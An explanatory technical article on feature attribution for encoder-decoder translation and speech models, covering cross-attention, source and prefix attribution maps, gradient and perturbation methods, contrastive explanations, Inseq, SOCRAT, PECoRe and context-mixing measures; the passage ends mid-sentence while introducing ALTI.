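# Feature Attribution for Sequence-to-Sequence Models: Encoder Context, Cross-Attention and the Importance of Tokens

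## What does an encoder-decoder model compute, and what is feature attribution?

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a score for how much it mattered. For a language model, the parts are tokens, the words and word fragments that the model takes in and writes out. Sequence-to-sequence models turn one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a Dutch one or a recording into a transcript. The classic design has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the whole input (the source) and produces one vector for each source position. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time, using both the encoder's vectors, through a step called cross-attention, and the tokens it has already written, called the prefix. Attribution is harder here than for a classifier because the encoder blends each source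 token with its neighbours before the decoder receives any of them, and because every prediction depends on the prefix as well as the source.

Decoder-only models, such as those behind chatbots, have largely replaced encoder-decoders for general-purpose work, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). In translation the two designs now compete. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) at Meta built a decoder-only family and OMT-NLLB, a 3-billion-parameter encoder-decoder that translates from 1,600 languages into 250. Much other recent translation work starts from decoder-only language models, and *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that such models clearly outperform NLLB, Meta's earlier encoder-decoder. Encoder-decoders remain more competitive in speech recognition. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, whose figures run to 27 March 2026,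 Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counted Transformer decoders in 32 of 78 entries for open models, more than any other decoder type. Cohere's Transcribe had the lowest average error rate on short English recordings, 5.42% of words. Cohere describes it as a 2-billion-parameter encoder-decoder with over 90% of its parameters in the encoder. Google's T5 line of text-to-text models, which began in 2019, also continues. In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) released encoder-decoders in three sizes, adapted from the decoder-only Gemma 3, and *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (October 2026) tests both T5 and T5Gemma 2.

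### One sentence through the model

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) present *Inseq*, a software toolkit for attribution in text generation. They used M2M-100, a multilingual translation model with 418 million parameters, to translate "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch. The output was "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which means "The male teacher loses *his* job". M2M-100 uses the Transformer architecture, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. The vector sizes below are those of the original Transformer.

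A tokenizer first splits the text into subword tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Frequent words usually stay whole, but a rarer word may be split, as when "Explanation" becomes "Expl" and "anation". The tokenizer also adds an end-of-sentence token, so if each of the five English words is one token, the source is $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_J)$ with $J = 6$. The model looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector of 512 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because nothing else in the architecture represents word order.

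Each encoder layer then applies self-attention. The layer multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position, scales the results, and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The new vector is the sum of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ the length of a key:

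$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Eight of these computations, called heads, run in parallel with different matrices and $d_k = 64$. A residual connection adds the block's input to its output, and a normalization step rescales the sum. A small feed-forward network, which also has a residual connection, then transforms each position separately.

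The encoder's self-attention runs in both directions, so the vector at "her" can take in information from "teacher" on its left and "job" on its right. This repeats in every layer (six in the original Transformer, twelve in M2M-100). The last layer produces one encoder output per source token, $e_1, \dots, e_J$. The output at "her" therefore also carries information from the rest of the sentence, an effect known as context mixing.

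The encoder runs once per input sentence, and the decoder runs once per output token. At step $t$ the decoder's input is the prefix $\mathbf{y}_{<t} = (y_0, \dots, y_{t-1})$, where $y_0$ is a special token that marks the start. Each decoder layer begins with masked self-attention, which works like the encoder's self-attention except that no position can attend to a later one. The layer sets the scores of later positions to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The mask is needed in training, where the decoder processes a whole reference translation in one pass and could otherwise copy the token it should predict from the next position. During generation, the later tokens do not exist yet.

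Cross-attention follows. The formula is the same, but the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder outputs. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, write the result of this block as

$$\widetilde{y}_t = \text{LN}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{J} F_t(e_j) + b + \widetilde{y}^{\,s}_t\right)$$

Here $F_t(e_j)$ is the vector that encoder output $e_j$ contributes, already multiplied by its attention weight and summed over the heads; $b$ is a constant; and LN is the normalization. The last term, $\widetilde{y}^{\,s}_t$, is the decoder's own state after masked self-attention, which the residual connection carries around cross-attention. In the first decoder layer, this state holds only prefix information. In higher layers, it also holds source information added by earlier cross-attention. A prediction can therefore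 depend mostly on the prefix, even though the cross-attention weights over the source always sum to 1.

In T5Gemma 2, Zhang and colleagues instead merged the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into a single module, in which one softmax covers both the prefix and the encoder outputs. The merge reduced the parameter count by 6.5% and lowered average quality by about 0.3 points. It also changes what an attention weight means, since the weights on the source no longer have to add up to 1 by themselves.

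After the last decoder layer, a linear map and one more softmax produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks a token, appends it to the prefix, and runs the decoder again, until it picks the end-of-sentence token. This is autoregressive decoding. The probability of a whole output $\mathbf{y}$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the step probabilities:

$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t}, \mathbf{x})$$

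For the Dutch sentence, the five factors were 0.69 for "De", 0.28 for "leraar", 0.35 for "verliest", 0.65 for "zijn" and 0.29 for "baan". Their product is about 0.013, excluding the factor for the end-of-sentence token.

The prefix in the formula doesn't have to be the model's own output. In forced decoding, someone supplies a fixed output and records the model's distribution at each step. Training usually works this way and is then called teacher forcing. Much attribution research also uses forced decoding, because it lets researchers study a reference translation or an alternative that the model did not write. Sarti and colleagues caution that the results become less reliable when the supplied text is very different from anything the model would produce.

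### Two attribution maps

A classifier makes one prediction, so one score per input token describes it. A translation needs a score for every pair of input token and output token, and the set of inputs grows as the output does: at step $t$ it contains the $J$ source tokens and the $t$ tokens of the prefix. The scores fall into two tables, or attribution maps. The source map is a full rectangle. The prefix map is a triangle, because a token cannot depend on tokens that come after it. These are the scores that Sarti and colleagues published for the example. They used Input × Gradient, a method that works from derivatives, and each row is one output word:

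| Output | *Source:* The | teacher | loses | her | job | *Prefix:* De | leraar | verliest | zijn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | | |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | | | |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | | |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

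The rows sum to between 0.57 and 0.86 rather than 1, presumably because the published table leaves out special tokens. In every row after the first, the two highest scores belong to the source word that a bilingual reader would match with the output word and to the preceding output word. For "baan" (job), the preceding "zijn" scores slightly higher than "job".

The row for "zijn" shows why the prefix map is useful. The source word "her" should settle the gender and has the top score, yet the output is masculine. "Teacher" has almost no score. On the prefix side, "leraar", the word for a male teacher, has 0.13, and Sarti and colleagues suspected that a bias towards masculine forms, in both the noun and the pronoun, caused the mistake. They checked by forced decoding, replacing "leraar" with the gender-neutral noun "leerkracht" and using the correct pronoun "haar" (her). After "leerkracht"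 the probability of "haar" was 0.20 higher than after "leraar", and the noun's score for the pronoun was 0.18 higher. This is a single sentence, offered as a way to form a hypothesis, but the source map alone gives no reason to suspect the noun. Ferrando and colleagues point out that most work on translation models before 2022 scored only the source. That can be enough for some purposes, such as finding out which source word an output word translates.

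Even together, the two maps treat the prefix at each step as given. "Teacher" has a score of 0.20 for "leraar", and "leraar" has a score of 0.13 for "zijn", so "teacher" may well have affected the pronoun through the noun. The score of 0.03 for "teacher" in the row for "zijn" doesn't include this indirect effect.

### Three families of methods, two standards

Researchers usually sort attribution methods into three families. Gradient methods take the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input embedding and treat inputs with large derivatives as important. Perturbation methods remove or alter part of the input and measure how far the prediction moves. Methods based on model internals use quantities the model already computes, mainly attention weights. The families overlap, since GradientSHAP, for example, combines derivatives with random perturbations. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah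 and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, add that the methods rest on different assumptions and can give divergent explanations of the same prediction, so users need a way to choose among them.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that researchers often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model arrived at its output. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have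 nothing to do with how the model computed those answers.

In translation, plausibility can be measured against human alignments, in which people mark the source word that each output word translates. The alignment error rate measures how far an attribution map disagrees with these alignments, so lower is better. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that comparison with human labels cannot establish faithfulness, because an explanation must also cover wrong predictions, and the labels record what the model should have done. In the Dutch example, the high score of "her" for "zijn" agrees with a human alignment, but this agreement doesn't show that "her" helped produce the masculine pronoun. For the first word, "De", "her" also has the top score, ahead of "The". That looks wrong and may be an artefact of the method, but it may also be accurate, since the encoder had mixed information from the whole sentence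 into every position before the decoder wrote anything.

Researchers test faithfulness by intervening on the model's input. In an erasure test, they delete the highest-scoring tokens and check whether the prediction changes, or delete the lowest-scoring tokens and check whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg say this kind of test rests on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which they do not fully endorse. The assumption fits an encoder-decoder poorly, because deleting "teacher" also changes the encoder outputs at "her" and "job".

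They also advise against simply calling a method faithful or unfaithful. A map is an approximation (35 numbers, for the Dutch sentence), so it loses information, and there will always be some input on which it is misleading. They would prefer that researchers measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input.

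## How do general attribution methods handle two inputs and an output written token by token?

Researchers developed most gradient and perturbation methods for classifiers, and apply them to an encoder-decoder by explaining one decoding step at a time. Let $\mathbf{v}_i$ be the embedding of one of the $J+t$ source and prefix tokens in the model's input at step $t$, and let $s_t$ be the number to explain, such as the probability of the token that the model wrote. Each method explains $s_t$ with one score $A_i$ per input token, using the same formula for source and prefix tokens.

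### The formulas

Saliency is the size of the gradient:

$$A_i = \lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{v}_i}\, s_t \rVert$$

A high score means that a small change to the embedding would move $s_t$ a lot. Input × gradient also multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself:

$$A_i = \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{v}_i}\, s_t$$

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) give a reason for this product in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*. They write the embedding lookup as the embedding matrix multiplied by a vector with a 1 at the source word's entry and 0 everywhere else. The derivative of the score $s_t$ with respect to that 1 is the dot product above, which is also the first-order estimate of how much $s_t$ would fall if the whole embedding were set to zero.

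That estimate can be poor, because a gradient only describes the model's behaviour very close to the actual input. Once a model is nearly certain of its next token, the gradient can be almost zero even for a word that the prediction depends on. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from an uninformative baseline input $\mathbf{v}'$ to the real input $\mathbf{v}$:

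$$A_i = (\mathbf{v}_i - \mathbf{v}'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{\mathbf{v}_i}\, s_t\big(\mathbf{v}' + \alpha(\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The scores of all tokens add up to $s_t(\mathbf{v}) - s_t(\mathbf{v}')$. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, so a mismatch in that total means there were too few steps. In their experiments with the Inseq toolkit, Sarti and colleagues kept the mismatch below 0.05, and their example code uses 300 steps. Ding and colleagues instead used SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the embeddings several times and averages the gradients.

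Occlusion, also called input erasure, does without gradients. It blanks one token, usually by setting its embedding to zero, and records the change:

$$A_i = s_t(\mathbf{v}) - s_t(\mathbf{v}_{\neg i})$$

In speech recognition the source has no words to blank, so SPES, a perturbation method for speech models, blanks regions of the spectrogram.

Occlusion directly measures what gradients approximate, as Yin and Neubig (2022) point out in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, but it usually takes more computation because the model has to run once for every altered input. The gap is smaller for an encoder-decoder with a fixed output, because blanking one source token and running the whole output through the decoder gives that token's score for every output token at once. Blanking one prefix token likewise gives its score for all the later ones. A complete map for $J$ source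 tokens and $T$ output tokens therefore takes about $J+T$ forward passes, compared with $T$ backward passes for saliency and $300T$ for integrated gradients with 300 steps.

### Which number to explain

If a translation could continue with either of two words that correspond to different source words, the explanation should depend on which word the model writes. Ding and colleagues argue that cross-attention weights can't reflect that choice because the decoder computes them before it picks a token. Gradient and occlusion scores do depend on the token, so using them requires choosing which scalar to use as $s_t$.

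The obvious candidates are the token's probability and its logit, the raw number that enters the final softmax. Write $z_k$ for the logit of token $k$ and $p_k$ for its probability. The gradients are related by

$$\nabla \log p_k = \nabla z_k - \sum_m p_m \nabla z_m$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The gradient of a log-probability thus compares the chosen token with a weighted average of all tokens. When $p_k$ is close to 1, that average consists almost entirely of the chosen token itself and the difference shrinks towards zero, which is the saturation problem again. The logit alone doesn't saturate in this way. However, an input that raises every logit equally will get a high score for $z_k$, even though the softmax cancels its effect.

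A third option is the difference between two candidate tokens. Yin and Neubig argue that an explanation of a single token mixes the evidence for many decisions, such as part of speech, number, tense and meaning. They therefore explain why the model preferred a target $y_t$ to a specific alternative, the foil $y_f$:

$$s_t = q(y_t \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}_{<t}) - q(y_f \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}_{<t})$$

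Here $q$ is the model's output for a token. If $q$ is the logit, this difference equals $\log(p_{y_t}/p_{y_f})$, and any effect that raises both logits equally cancels. For input × gradient and occlusion, the contrastive map is the map for the target minus the map for the foil. This doesn't hold for saliency, because the norm of a difference is not the difference of the norms.

Yin and Neubig give five English-to-French examples from MarianMT, a family of Transformer translation models. In one, the model is translating "You cannot bring your dog here" and has produced "Vous ne pouvez pas amener". The next word is "votre", the polite form of "your". An ordinary input × gradient map gives high scores only to source words, but English "your" doesn't mark politeness. With the familiar form "ton" as the foil, the prefix words "Vous" and "pouvez", which set the level of politeness, also get high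 scores.

Their quantitative evidence comes from decoder-only models and pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical choice, such as "herself" against "himself" after "Katherine can't help". Simple rules mark the word that determines the correct choice, and the test measures how high an attribution method ranks that word. For this kind of agreement in GPT-2, contrastive scores raised the mean reciprocal rank (1 if the deciding word always comes first) from 0.48 to 0.81 for saliency and from 0.76 to 0.96 for occlusion. For agreement between a determiner and the noun right after it, they lowered it from 0.98 to 0.60 for input × gradient, probably because ordinary maps tend to score the preceding token highest, and in these sentences that token is the deciding word. The gain from contrast was generally larger when the deciding word was further away. These results measure plausibility,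 since the rules encode what a grammarian would expect.

The foil also limits what the map can show. A map for "votre" against "ton" leaves out whatever led the model to write a possessive at all.

### A baseline for each input

Integrated gradients and occlusion both need a stand-in for missing information, and an encoder-decoder needs one for the source and one for the prefix. The zero vector is a common choice, but it doesn't remove a token. The model still adds the position vector, the encoder still computes a key and a value at that position, and other positions can still attend to it. The user also has to decide whether to replace the source's end-of-sentence token and the decoder's start token, which represent no word but which the model may rely on.

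Integrated gradients also requires a choice of which embeddings to interpolate between baseline and input. Interpolating only the source, with the prefix fixed, gives source scores that add up to the change in $s_t$ between the baseline source and the actual source, given that prefix. Interpolating both gives scores that divide the combined change between source and prefix, and the division depends on both baselines. The intermediate points then also contain interpolated prefix embeddings, which the decoder was not trained on. Saliency needs no baseline. Input × gradient needs no explicit one, but interpreting its scores as estimates of the effect of removing a token assumes a baseline of zero.

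### From vectors to words

Every formula with a gradient first gives one number per embedding dimension, and a merging rule has to reduce these to one number per token. For example, if the gradient is (3, −3) and the embedding is (1, 1), their dot product is 0 because the two dimensions cancel. Multiplying the vectors element by element and taking the L2 norm (the ordinary length) of the result gives about 4.2. Both procedures are called input × gradient. Sarti and colleagues used the L2 norm in their study of gender bias. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also used it, and found that it always worked better for their purposes than averaging the dimensions. A norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a word supported or opposed the prediction.

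The choice of merging rule can have a large effect. Ding and colleagues turned attribution maps into word alignments and compared them with human ones, using forced decoding of reference translations. On a German–English Transformer, the dot product, which has the neater derivation, had an alignment error rate of 77.7%. The mean absolute value of the gradient had 51.1%, and plain attention weights had 53.4%. After SmoothGrad, both merging rules had an error rate of 36.4%. On a convolutional model, the unsmoothed dot product did better than the mean absolute gradient (33.1% against 39.0%).

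They also warn that when a word such as "the" occurs twice in the source and both positions share one copy of its embedding, the two gradients merge and both positions get the same score. Giving each position its own copy fixes this.

Subword scores also need merging. For a split word such as "Explanation", one can add the pieces' scores, average them or keep the largest. Adding favours words with many pieces. If the scores are signed vectors, adding them before taking the norm lets them cancel, whereas taking the norms first doesn't. A split output word also has a row in the map for each piece, each with a different prefix. In their gender study, Sarti and colleagues avoided merging scores for long source words by using only the first piece's score.

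Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescale the source scores for each output token so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This keeps the ranking but removes information about how strongly the source as a whole affected that token, so the scaled maps can't be used to compare the source with the prefix.

### Attribution to the encoder output

Layer gradient × activation applies input × gradient to a hidden layer. At the last layer of the encoder, the score of source position $j$ is

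$$A_j = e_j \cdot \nabla_{e_j}\, s_t$$

Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose this layer because the decoder reads its vectors directly; at the first layer, the method would simply be input × gradient. The chain rule shows how the two differ:

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{v}_i}\, s_t = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \left(\frac{\partial e_j}{\partial \mathbf{v}_i}\right)^{T} \nabla_{e_j}\, s_t$$

A source word's embedding can affect the prediction through every encoder output, and the gradient at the embedding adds up all of these routes. The gradient at the encoder output $e_j$ covers only what the decoder takes from position $j$, whichever word that information came from. If the encoder has moved information about "teacher" into the vector at "her", attribution to the embeddings credits "teacher" and attribution to the encoder outputs credits "her". Both results are correct, but the second is about positions, and reading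 it as being about words assumes that each encoder output still represents its own word. One way to check that assumption is value zeroing, which zeroes a token's value vector and measures how much the vectors at other positions change.

Stopping at the encoder output avoids the noise a gradient picks up on its way back through the encoder, but it gives no scores for the prefix. Prefix scores can come from the decoder's input embeddings, though the two sets of scores may not be on the same scale.

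Some evidence suggests that the method tracks real effects, at least in a decoder-only model. Sarti and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 with contrastive pairs such as "Paris" and "Rome" after a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Averaged over 1,000 statements, the scores picked out much the same layers as earlier experiments that restored activations one at a time and measured the effect. Sarti and colleagues note that their method needs only one forward and one backward pass but gives no causal guarantee.

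### What a fixed prefix hides

In the Dutch example, the map left out any effect that "teacher" had on the pronoun through the noun. Such an omission can be large. In a hypothetical case, a model translates "The nurse arrived" into French as "L'infirmière est arrivée". The English sentence doesn't specify the nurse's gender, and the model chose the feminine noun "infirmière". French grammar then requires the feminine ending on "arrivée". In the row for "arrivée", a per-step map will give "arrived" a high score for the verb and "infirmière" a high score for the ending. "Nurse" will probably get a very low score, even though it is the reason "infirmière" is there.

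One can write the two effects separately. Let $\mathbf{x}'$ be the source with "nurse" replaced by "gardener", and let $\mathbf{y}'_{<t}$ be the prefix that the model writes for it, "Le jardinier est". The full effect of the replacement on the score of "arrivée" is

$$s_t(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}_{<t}) - s_t(\mathbf{x}', \mathbf{y}'_{<t}) = \big[s_t(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}_{<t}) - s_t(\mathbf{x}', \mathbf{y}_{<t})\big] + \big[s_t(\mathbf{x}', \mathbf{y}_{<t}) - s_t(\mathbf{x}', \mathbf{y}'_{<t})\big]$$

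The first bracket is the direct effect, with the French prefix held fixed. It is probably small, because after "L'infirmière est" the model would write a feminine ending whatever the English sentence contained. The second bracket is the effect that passes through the prefix, which is most of the total here. Every formula above holds the prefix fixed while it varies the source, so source scores reflect only the direct effect. Contrastive scores don't solve this, because using "arrivé" as the foil will make "infirmière" stand out more clearly without doing the same for "nurse".

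A per-step map correctly shows that "infirmière" decides the ending at that step. But anyone tracing a gender error to its origin in the source would have to follow the chain by hand, from "arrivée" to "infirmière" and then to "nurse".

### Changing the source and decoding again

The alternative is to alter the source sentence, have the model translate it again from scratch, and see which output words change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) did this in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*. Their method, SOCRAT, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. They tested it on Microsoft's Azure translation service, their own neural model and a human translator.

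SOCRAT starts by generating variants of the source sentence. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and rebuilds it, adds noise to the vector and decodes the result. From "Students said they looked forward to his class" it produced "Producers said they looked forward to his cities", and less sensible sentences when the noise was stronger. The model then translates each variant, 100 of them in the translation experiments. For every token $y_k$ of the original translation, SOCRAT fits a logistic regression that predicts whether the token appears in the new translation $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}$ from which original source tokens survive in the variant $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$:

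$$P(y_k \in \tilde{\mathbf{y}} \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}}) = \sigma\big(\boldsymbol{\theta}_k^{T}\, \phi(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})\big)$$

$\phi(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})$ is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per original source token, and $\sigma$ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The coefficients $\boldsymbol{\theta}_k$ are the attribution scores. Because the regression is Bayesian, each coefficient has an uncertainty estimate, which SOCRAT uses when it groups strongly connected source and output tokens into chunks.

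In the nurse example, variants without "nurse" would mostly lose both "infirmière" and "arrivée", so "nurse" would get a high coefficient for both. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found this pattern in Azure's translations of English sentences that didn't specify gender. The source word "doctor" was strongly connected to the masculine "ce" ("this") as well as to "médecin", and "charming" was connected to the feminine noun "danseuse". They say grammar doesn't explain these links. The link from "doctor" to "ce" can't have passed through the French noun, because "ce" comes before it, so the model must already have selected a gender when it wrote the determiner.

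They also tested SOCRAT on a case where they knew the right answer. They took about 6,000 English–French pairs in which the French used the familiar "tu" and put the word "However" in front of the English. They then trained a model on these together with a million pairs that never contained "however". In a new translation, SOCRAT linked "However" strongly to "tu" and "peux", and removing "However" from the source made the model switch to the formal register. This is good evidence that SOCRAT can find a strong planted cause, although real causes are rarely this obvious.

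Decoding again also has drawbacks. The coefficient for "nurse" measures its total effect, so it doesn't separate a direct influence on the ending from one that passed through "infirmière". The method gives no scores for the prefix. The regression only records whether a token appears anywhere in the new translation, because positions no longer match once the output is free to change. It also adds up the contributions of the source words, and so makes the same independence assumption as erasure tests. A free translation may also differ for reasons unrelated to the word of interest, since each variant can change several words at once.

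### Inseq

Few attribution libraries supported text generation when Sarti and colleagues released Inseq in 2023. Inseq connects translation and language models from Hugging Face's Transformers library to attribution methods, mostly from Captum, another open-source library. Version 0.4.0 included the gradient methods described above, attention weights, occlusion and LIME, which fits a simple local model to the predictions on perturbed inputs.

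Inseq has a setting for most of the choices in this section. By default, it lets the model generate an output and then attributes it token by token. If the user supplies an output, Inseq forces the decoder to follow that text. The `attribute_target` option adds the prefix to the attributed inputs. The example code leaves this option out and gets only the source map, so it is easy to omit the prefix without noticing. Sarti and colleagues recommend including the prefix in most cases and excluding it for word alignment. In one demonstration, Flan-T5, a T5 model trained to follow instructions, answered a yes-or-no question with "yes" and stopped, and its prediction that the output should end there relied on the "yes" in the prefix.

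Inseq users can set the score $s_t$ to the probability, the entropy of the whole distribution or the difference between two tokens, or write their own function. Components called aggregators merge dimensions and subwords, and another component subtracts one map from another. Inseq had no built-in test of faithfulness, so users had to judge the quality of the results themselves. Sarti and colleagues advise against using its explanations in high-risk or user-facing settings.

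In their study of Turkish, the results depended on the attribution method. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it". They put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir ..." ("He/She is a ...") and had a MarianMT model translate it into English. The model wrote "she" for only 5 of the 49. They then correlated the attribution score of the occupation word with how far that job's gender split in US labour statistics is from 50/50. The correlation was significant for saliency (0.25) and input × gradient (0.22), but not for integrated gradients (0.09), although all three explained the same predictions by the same model. The probability of the chosen pronoun had a correlation of 0.01 with the same gender imbalance.

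The contrastive version forced the decoder to output both "She is a ..." and "He is a ...". For "technician", "He" was more probable by 0.46. Across all jobs, the advantage of "He" fell as the share of women in the job rose, with a correlation of −0.44. The two correlations use different labour statistics, so one can't compare them directly, but the difference between the pronouns' probabilities clearly carried information that the single probability didn't.

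### PECoRe: which context did a translation rely on?

A contrastive explanation normally starts from a word that a researcher already finds interesting, such as a pronoun. PECoRe, the method introduced in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023), is designed to find such words automatically in the output of translation models that also receive the preceding sentences. In the models tested, the encoder receives the preceding source sentences. In most of them, the decoder also writes translations of those sentences before translating the current one, so context can enter through the source, the prefix or both.

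The first step finds the output tokens that depend on context. The model translates the sentence with its context. It then runs again without the context, while forced decoding keeps it to the same translation. This gives two distributions over the vocabulary at every token, $P_{\text{ctx}}$ and $P_{\text{no}}$, which differ only because of the context. PECoRe can compare them by the probability of the written token or by the KL divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary:

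$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{y} P_{\text{ctx}}(y) \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{P_{\text{no}}(y)}$$

In the main tests, PECoRe marked a token as context-sensitive if its value was more than one standard deviation above the sentence's average.

The second step finds the responsible context words by taking the gradient of a contrastive score with respect to each context token and keeping the tokens with the largest gradient norms. Sarti and colleagues tried two scores, the probability difference and the KL divergence. The probability difference is less contrastive than it looks, because $P_{\text{no}}$ doesn't depend on the context tokens. Its gradient with respect to them is zero, which leaves only the ordinary saliency of $P_{\text{ctx}}$. The gradient of the KL divergence keeps the comparison, because it weights each candidate token by how much the context raised or lowered its probability. In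 the experiments, the two scores were the most robust of the methods tested, though results varied widely between examples.

These experiments used 650 English–French examples in which people had marked the ambiguous words and the context that resolves them. The largest fine-tuned bilingual model handled 83% of the pronoun examples from film subtitles correctly. It needed the context for only 58% of the examples and was right without it in another 25%, usually because its default, such as the masculine, matched the answer. A correct translation is therefore weak evidence that a model used its context. For finding context-sensitive tokens, KL divergence did at least as well as the single-token measures, while the share of total saliency that fell on the context did poorly. Some of PECoRe's apparent mistakes were real dependencies that the human labels didn't cover, such as choosing "vous"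 or "toi" to match earlier sentences.

On ordinary Wikipedia text, PECoRe found unexpected translation errors. One model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00", which PECoRe attributed to the time "10:00" in the previous sentence. Sarti and colleagues present their evaluation as a test of plausibility, but there are no human labels for errors like this, so the explanations are best treated as hypotheses. One could test this one by deleting "10:00" and translating again.

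PECoRe can also miss effects of context that reach a token through the prefix. In one example, a model translated "goods" as "biens" because the previous sentence had used that word; without the context it wrote "marchandises". "Biens" is masculine and "marchandises" feminine, so the translation of "taxed" also changed from "taxées" to "taxés". PECoRe marked "biens" as context-sensitive but not "taxés". The runs with and without context use the same prefix, so "biens" is already in place when the model reaches "taxés", and the masculine ending is likely in both.

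## Does an encoder output still represent the word at its position?

Gradients at the encoder output and cross-attention weights both score positions, so they apply to words only to the extent that each encoder output still represents its own word. Context mixing weakens this correspondence, and the effect builds up with depth because each layer after the first mixes vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. In the first encoder layer, the vector at "her" in "The teacher loses her job" can take in information from the vectors at "teacher" and "job", which so far represent single words. In the second layer it can do so again, but those vectors now also carry information from the rest of the sentence.

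Residual connections have the opposite effect because they give the original word a direct path to the top of the encoder. How much of the word remains in the output depends on the balance between attention and the residual connections, and attention weights don't measure that balance.

### One attention block as a sum

Kobayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, dealt with this by splitting the block's output into one vector per input token. Let $u_j$ be the vector that enters the block at position $j$. To update position $i$, head $h$ multiplies $u_j$ by a value matrix $W_V^h$, an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}^h$ and an output matrix $W_O^h$. Summed over the heads, position $j$ supplies

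$$F_i(u_j) = \sum_{h} W_O^h\, \alpha_{ij}^h\, W_V^h\, u_j$$

The block adds up these vectors, a constant $b$ and the residual $u_i$, and normalizes the result:

$$\widetilde{u}_i = \text{LN}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J} F_i(u_j) + b + u_i\Big)$$

The normalization is the obstacle to reading this as a plain sum. For a vector $z$ it is

$$\text{LN}(z) = \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear operations, so applying them to a sum gives the same result as applying them to each part and then adding. Dividing by $\sigma(z)$ is not linear. But for a given sentence the model has already computed $\sigma$ for the whole sum, and it is just a number, $s$. Dividing every part by this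 same $s$ gives a linear map, $L(z) = \frac{1}{s}\,(z - \mu(z)) \odot \gamma$, and the output becomes

$$\widetilde{u}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{J} T_i(u_j) + \epsilon, \qquad T_i(u_j) = \begin{cases} L(F_i(u_j)) & \text{if } j \neq i \\ L(F_i(u_i) + u_i) & \text{if } j = i \end{cases}$$

with $\epsilon = L(b) + \beta$. The residual goes into the token's own vector because it comes from the same position.

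This identity is exact for the given sentence, but it doesn't predict what the block would output if a token changed, because the attention weights and $s$ would change too.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured token $j$'s contribution by the Euclidean length of $T_i(u_j)$. In 32 masked language models (encoder-only models such as BERT that learn by filling in hidden words), they found that the residual connection and the normalization largely cancel attention's mixing.

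### ALTI: comparing each vector with the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the decomposition and replaced the length. They had two objections to it. Length ignores direction, and the transformed vectors point in quite varied directions, especially in the lower layers. Some dimensions also have abnormally large values, which a Euclidean length squares. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), therefore measures how far each transformed vector lies from the output, using the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries:

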